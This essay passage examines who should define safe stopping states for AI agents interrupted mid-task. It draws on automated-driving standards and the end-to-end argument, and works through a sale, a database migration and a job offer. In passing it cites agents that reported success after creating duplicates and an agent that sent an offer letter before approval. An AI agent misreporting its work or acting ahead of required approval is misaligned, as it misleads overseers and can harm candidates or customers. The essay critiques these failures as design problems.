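The caller may also not know which state it has left behind. Let *B* be the set of states that fit everything the caller has observed. Let *h*ₚ(*s*, *t*) be the harm to party *p* if the work is now in state *s* and the agent does nothing more for a time *t*. Let *L*ₚ be the most harm that *p* should have to accept. Leaving the work alone for a time *D* is then safe for a group of parties if

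*h*ₚ(*s*, *t*) ≤ *L*ₚ

for every party *p* in the group, every state *s* in *B* and every *t* up to *D*.

After the charge times out, *B* contains both "charged" and "not charged", so stopping is safe only if both states are tolerable. Zhu and colleagues use a similar condition in their planner, which treats a recovery as complete only if every state consistent with the evidence meets the approved goal, the resource limits and the safety rules.

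The condition can hold even if the outcome stays unknown. If the shop authorises the $240 instead of collecting it and the authorisation times out, the customer's card either has a temporary hold or doesn't, and both are tolerable for half an hour. The limits *L*ₚ are a different kind of input, because they express what people should have to put up with, which no service's records contain.

A safe partial state must also let the agent continue or undo the work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document at checkpoint A and a later edit at checkpoint B. The later edit fails a required check, so the agent should resume from A even though B is newer. An agent that leaves work unfinished should therefore record which operations can continue it and which can undo it.

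### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

SAE International (2021), a standards body, defines a "minimal risk condition" for automated cars in its document J3016 as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure, the car may stop in its lane, pull over or return to its depot. Who is expected to reach this condition depends on the level of driving automation. At Levels 1 and 2 it is the driver, at Level 3 it is a person who stands ready to take over, and at Levels 4 and 5 it is the automated system.

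Some lessons from driving apply to business software. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the levels of driving automation to such software, which rolls back to a stable state where a car would stop.

The standard for a safe partial state has to come from outside the agent, though that alone doesn't make the service owner the right source. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the condition a driving system can attain from the one people should expect of it. Suppose a car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. Stopping in the traffic lane may be the best it can now do, but the car itself still drives, and a working system would have reached the shoulder. If the standard were whatever the system could manage, every system that stopped anywhere would meet it. Agents could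 have the same problem. An agent without a refund tool can't refund a customer, so if its own abilities set the standard, any sale it left unrefunded would count as safe.

A stopped car can also harm people who had no part in the trip. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such cases, including one from Austin in which a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available and may not be safe. They find that the rules cover how a car reaches the stop but hardly cover what happens afterwards. EU rules let a car leave the condition after a check confirms that the cause is gone, but they contain no procedure for a car whose fault remains.

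The comparison fails in other ways. Unlike a stopped car, the sale can keep changing after the agent stops, because a delayed charge may go through and the warehouse may ship the parcel. A car can detect that it has stopped, but after a timeout an agent can't be sure what it has done. J3016's definition concerns the risk of a crash, while a sale involves money and promises among several parties. Rollback isn't always available either, since an agent can't undo a delivered email.

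J3016's "failure mitigation strategy" is a closer match for part of the problem. This vehicle function, which is separate from the driving system, stops the car when the driving system is incapacitated. An expiring hold works the same way because the payment company releases the customer's money even if the agent has crashed.

### The case for the service owner

The argument for letting the service owner define safe partial states has four premises:

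1. Whether a partial state is acceptable depends on the service's own rules, such as how long an authorised payment stays valid.
2. The owner knows those rules, and the agent sees only the interface.
3. Only the owner can enforce a deadline or refuse a call.
4. One declaration by the owner serves every agent.

Ordinary business practice gives the argument some support. *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (Pat Helland, 2007, later revised) describes how companies cooperate without a shared transaction. One party asks another for a tentative operation, much like a hold. A warehouse, for example, sets stock aside for an order that may not go ahead. Helland compares this to business contracts, with their time commitments, cancellation clauses and reserved resources. The warehouse carries the uncertainty, so it has a good claim to set the terms.

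*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) formalizes such terms. Each contract specifies the possible states, a constraint on them, the tools the agent may use, and a control tool that only the enforcing system can run. Between the agent's calls, the control tool can wait, correct the state or carry out a prescribed termination procedure. If the payment company wrote such a contract, the control tool would release the $240 when the hold ran out. The definition doesn't settle who should write the contract.

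### Objections to each premise

A service's rules settle only part of what makes a state acceptable, because two states that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose an agent switches a driver's car insurance. "Policy cancelled" is an ordinary final state for the old insurer, and "quote held for 14 days" is an ordinary state for the new one. Both insurers could truthfully declare their state safe, but the driver would be uninsured. Trofimov and Novikov use the term "commit sphere" for the smallest set of effects that must become final together. Here it contains the cancellation and the new policy, and neither insurer sees both.

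The user's purpose matters too. Suppose the shop has collected the $240 and then finds that the jacket is out of stock until next week. A customer who needs it for a wedding on Saturday should get a refund, while another customer might be willing to wait. The payment company's records look the same in both cases.

The owner of a system knows the system's rules, but not what happens outside it. A payment company knows when a hold on a customer's credit lapses, but not that the customer needed that credit for rent. The tool's publisher may also be a third party that copied the rules from the owner's documentation. More importantly, the owner can publish its rules so that the agent knows them too. This supports a duty to inform, which is weaker than a right to decide which partial states are safe.

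The enforcement premise is the strongest of the four. A client could set its own timer and cancel the payment at 10:30, but this fails if the client is down at that time or if a delayed authorisation arrives after the cancellation. Using the payment company's clock avoids both problems.

A trusted intermediary can enforce a deadline if the parties hand it control, so the word "only" is still too strong. When someone buys a house through an escrow company, the buyer, the seller and the lender each make an agreement with that company, and Helland notes that it alone controls the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects, when necessary, to whoever controls the environment in which the agent acts. That may be the company deploying the agent, the platform provider or both.

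An owner that can enforce a deadline isn't necessarily a fair judge of it. A sold, non-refundable ticket is a safe state for the airline, which has the money. Free trials show the conflict more clearly. When a trial turns into a paid subscription after 14 days, the owner has chosen the permitted state, the deadline, the exit and the default, and the default costs the user money.

If ten clients connect to fifty services and each client's developers work out the rules themselves, they have to produce 500 sets of rules. If the service owners declare the rules instead, fifty declarations are enough, provided that all ten clients can read the format. Publishing a declaration centrally doesn't make it accurate, though, and a mistake in one would reach all ten clients at once.

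Together, the premises justify the owner's authority over the states of its own resource. They don't extend it to the task as a whole.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) addresses where to place this kind of responsibility, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The data can go wrong on the first disk, in memory, on the network or on the second disk. A network that never loses a bit removes only one of these threats, so the program still has to read the finished copy, compute a checksum (a short value derived from the contents) and compare it with the original's. With that check in place, a better network only reduces the number of retries. The paper concludes that some functions need knowledge held by the applications at the two ends, so a lower layer can provide at most an incomplete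 version of them.

On this view, each service in the sale is like the network. The payment company can guarantee its payment states, and the order system can guarantee its reservations. The shop still has to check that one payment, one order and one email belong to the same sale, because no single service sees all three.

Saltzer and colleagues also describe a case in which people mistook the lower guarantee for the higher one. A network at MIT checked data on every hop between gateways but left it unprotected inside each gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers who thought the network was reliable repeatedly sent source files through it, and the files' owners eventually had to check them by hand against old printouts. A developer who reads "safe until 10:30" in three separate declarations could similarly assume that the sale as a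 whole is safe until then.

The argument still allows owners a role, because which party counts as an "end" depends on the question. Saltzer and colleagues point out that two people talking on the telephone prefer a short gap in the sound to a delay, while somebody recording a message for later wants accuracy, so the same network should behave differently for each. If the question is whether the customer has paid, the payment company is the end. An application needs confirmation that the work was or wasn't done, and only the system responsible for the work can originate that answer.

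The end-to-end argument also relies on ends that keep trying. In one of Saltzer and colleagues' examples, an airline reservation agent (a person) persists through crashes and delays until the system confirms or refuses the booking, so the system doesn't need to preserve every unconfirmed request. An AI agent that has lost its context may never return to the task. When the owner then expires the partial state, it does something the absent agent can't, which goes beyond the performance improvement that Saltzer and colleagues allow lower layers to provide.

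Some endpoints also don't deserve trust. Rickard recalls in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design* that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the internet had many users who might not have others' interests at heart. A payment company, for example, has to refuse an excessive refund whatever the agent's reasons.

Helland's account suggests how the two sides could divide the work. A warehouse that accepts a tentative operation sets the terms of the reservation and agrees to let the order system decide whether to use it.

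Helland concedes that systems such as Google's Spanner offer strongly consistent transactions at very large scale, which would remove many partial states. But most developers can't use such systems, and applications often have to cross trust boundaries, as the shop does with a payment company. His scheme also requires each side to keep a lasting record of its dealings with the other, which he calls an activity. The payment company would have one, and the client has to store the other.

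### Rival answers

**The agent decides.** The agent has usually read the whole conversation, and it can respond to a situation that nobody foresaw. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, has a sensible routine for interruptions in which the agent stops making changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports that it has paused, and waits for explicit permission to resume. But if a customer has already paid for a purchase, pausing can also cause harm, and the routine doesn't limit how long the pause may last.

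An agent that decides for itself where it can stop can call any partial state acceptable. *Do Not Restart* (2026), which examines how one model can take over another's half-finished task, warns that omissions are hard to detect if the successor defines its own target. Li's agents usually reported success after creating a duplicate, which gives little reason to rely on their own account of the state they leave.

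**The client's developer decides.** A developer can put the rules in ordinary code with durable storage. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, has the software around the agents manage compensation, timeouts and partial results. The rules for withdrawing an agent's authority must also cover operations already in progress. Leaving these decisions to the developer works well if the shop builds a client for its own checkout. The developer of a general assistant doesn't know every service's rules, and can't tell whether a customer needs an order in time for a wedding or can wait.

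**The user decides in advance.** The user sets the purpose of the task and can state a condition such as "cancel if the jacket can't arrive by Friday". In *Do Not Restart*, a choice the user has confirmed, such as a particular invoice, binds the remaining work even before any tool has changed anything. But few people would write instructions for six partial states before buying a jacket.

Users also change their requests during a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes an agent that was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the final comparison was wrong. A user could likewise replace an instruction they gave before the task began, and the client would need to apply the new one to work already under way.

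**An industry standard could define safe partial states.** A shared vocabulary would let software from different companies read the same declaration. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) defines fourteen task states, nine of them taken from A2A, an existing specification. These states describe the agent's task but not the state of the services it uses. For example, a sale can be "canceled" whether or not the customer has paid. "Timed-out" is a final state in ASP, although a charge made during the task may still go through.

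Automated driving again gives some idea of how such standards develop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) compares several sources and finds that they name different actors to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) offered a taxonomy of stops more than four years after the 2021 edition of J3016. Agreeing on terms takes time, and a standard that had to set acceptable delays for jackets, databases and job offers would probably take much longer.

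### Dividing the decision

The objections to the owner mostly concern the task, and the objections to the rivals mostly concern the service. That suggests a division. The owner declares, for each resource, the states in which it lets work rest, the deadline for each, the exits, and what happens if nobody acts. Whoever composes the task chooses among these. In the sale that is the shop, and for a private errand it is the user, with help from the client. The composer would proceed as follows:

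1. It reads the declarations of all the services involved and adds any condition that spans them, such as "never without insurance".
2. It rules out combinations of states that break such a condition.
3. It takes the earliest deadline among the remaining states and subtracts the time needed to finish or cancel.
4. It chooses an exit for each remaining state and has the client save these choices before the first call.

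The agent can propose choices and carry them out, and a standard can supply the format.

Under this arrangement, an owner may still offer only one state, "sold, no refunds". The composer can then only choose whether to make the call, though it at least learns this beforehand. Owners lose sales by offering holds, so many will offer short ones or none unless customers or regulators press them.

The customer whose credit is tied up and the ambulance crew in Austin have no say in the definition because they are neither owners nor composers. A declaration can list who is harmed by waiting, but it can't make anyone give that harm proper weight. When a general assistant handles a one-line request, there may be no real composer. The assistant would then have to ask the user or let the owner's defaults apply, which is a reason to examine those defaults closely.

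The table applies each answer to the sale, to a half-applied change to a database, and to a job offer that goes out before the company has approved it.

| Who decides | Sale | Half-applied database change | Job offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service owner alone | Payment stays collected indefinitely; nobody looks for the missing order | Good, if the database team knows which programs read the data | Mail service delivers the letter |
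| Agent | Has to guess after a timeout | May resume from the newest state although it failed a check | Waits if it notices that approval is pending |
| Client's developer | Good in the shop's own client | Needs rules written for this database | Can block the letter if the client recognises it as an offer |
| User in advance | Settles whether to refund or wait | Good only if the user knows the database | One instruction is enough |
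| Industry standard | Shows "timed-out", whether or not the customer has paid | Shows "failed", without the number of records changed | Could show "awaiting-approval" after the letter has gone |
| Owner declares, composer chooses | Hold expires by itself; shop decides about the rest | Team declares the stopping points and chooses among them | Works only if some system can refuse to send the letter |

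### A sample declaration for the sale

For the sale, the payment company would publish a declaration for each payment. Li's test environment offers a partial example, since its tools had machine-readable descriptions that gave the fields that identify a write, the tool for looking up that write, the delay before it becomes visible, and the compensating action. The sketch below adds states, deadlines and defaults, all with invented values.

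```
resource: payment
identified_by: order_number
lookup: get_payment
visible_in_lookup: at once
delayed_requests_arrive_within: 5 minutes

state: authorised
  holds: amount set aside, not collected
  safe_until: 30 minutes after authorisation
  if_nobody_acts: becomes cancelled
  exits: capture_payment, cancel_payment
  cost_of_waiting: customer cannot spend the amount

state: captured
  holds: shop has collected the amount
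  safe_until: no limit
  if_nobody_acts: stays captured
  exits: refund_payment (processing fee not returned)
  cost_of_waiting: customer has paid

state: cancelled
  final: yes

state: refunded
  final: yes

not_covered: whether an order or a delivery follows
```

Suppose the agent requests the authorisation at 10:00 and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, it may have succeeded, or it may still arrive as late as 10:05. A hold placed at 10:05 lasts until 10:35, so the agent can stop at once and the customer's credit will be free by 10:35 in all three cases. If the agent wants to continue, it can find out what happened by looking up the authorisation just after 10:05. Both options rely on the five-minute limit on late arrival, which few services publish.

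From its own point of view, the payment company can accurately enter "no limit" for a captured payment, but that does not help a customer who has paid and has no order. The shop adds its own rule, for example that a collected payment may exist without an order for at most one hour, after which the shop refunds it unless the customer has agreed to wait. A scheduled program on the shop's own system should enforce this rule, so that it still works if the agent has stopped.

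The shop owns the order system and can refuse calls there. If it refuses to create an order without a valid payment, the states "order" and "order and email" can no longer occur. If its email tool also refuses to send a confirmation without an order number, "email" and "charge and email" can no longer occur either. That leaves two of the six partial states, a charge alone and a charge with an order. The shop has to make the second refusal in a tool it runs itself, because the outside mail service will send whatever it receives.

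MCP has no field for such a declaration, so for now only clients written for this format could use it.

### A half-applied database migration

A migration is a change to the structure of a database. In this invented example, a company stores each customer's full name in one column and wants separate columns for first and last names. An agent adds the new columns and starts copying the names of one million customers into them in batches of 10,000. It confirms 43 batches, and the next one times out.

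At least 430,000 customers now have names in both places, and up to 10,000 more may. The right way to recover from the half-finished batches in Li's tests is to check which rows are missing and send only those. Recovering the name migration is easier because copying a name is idempotent, so the agent can repeat the whole batch.

The company can leave the database like this for a week only if three conditions hold, and the agent may not see them. The company's programs must still read the old column, since 56% or 57% of the new entries are empty. They must write every change to both places, or a customer who changes their surname after the agent has copied it will have two different names on record. The old column must also still exist, because if someone has deleted it, the missing names survive only in a backup.

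The team that runs the database could declare one stopping point, "copying", with those conditions and a 14-day limit. There would be two ways to leave it, resuming from the last checked batch or removing the new columns. Deleting the old column is the dangerous step, so the team can withhold permission for it until a final count matches.

The case for the owner is strongest here because the rules are internal, and the team knows them and can enforce them. The team normally also wants the migration, so the owner and the composer are the same. The most likely gap is a program that reads the data without the team's knowledge. If the marketing department has already pointed a mailing program at the new columns, the stopping point is safe for the programs on the team's list, but more than half of the marketing letters will begin without a name.

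### A job offer sent before approval

In Trofimov and Novikov's hiring example, an agent sends an offer letter while approval is pending, and the company then denies approval. If the agent uses ordinary email, the owners' declarations fail completely. "Delivered" is a final state for the mail service, and "approval pending" is a normal state that the approval system may allow for weeks. Neither owner has any reason to object to its own system's state, because the harm comes from the two states occurring together.

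The combination also isn't safe for any length of time, because the candidate may resign from another job an hour after reading the letter. The company may be able to withdraw, depending on the law and the letter's wording, but withdrawing wouldn't restore that job. *Do Not Restart* describes the general hazard that an agent working step by step can reach an unrecoverable state before it discovers that a later step lacks a valid input, in this case the approval.

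Prevention is simpler. The user can tell the agent never to send an offer before approval, or the client can hold outgoing letters until the approval system reports a decision. Holding the letters is more reliable, because a model can overlook an instruction, but the client has to recognise which letters are offers.

A system's owner can help define a safe partial state if the whole step happens inside that system. A recruiting service could give each offer the states "draft", "awaiting approval", "approved" and "sent", and refuse to send anything that isn't approved. This works only if the agent can't write to the candidate some other way, so the company should also remove the agent's general email tool or restrict its recipients.

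If the company has to contact the candidate early, it can make the offer conditional. A letter can partly serve as a hold if it states that the offer depends on final approval, who gives that approval, and that a decision is expected by Friday. The candidate can then wait until Friday before resigning. No declaration by the mail service could have provided this protection, because it comes from the text of the letter.
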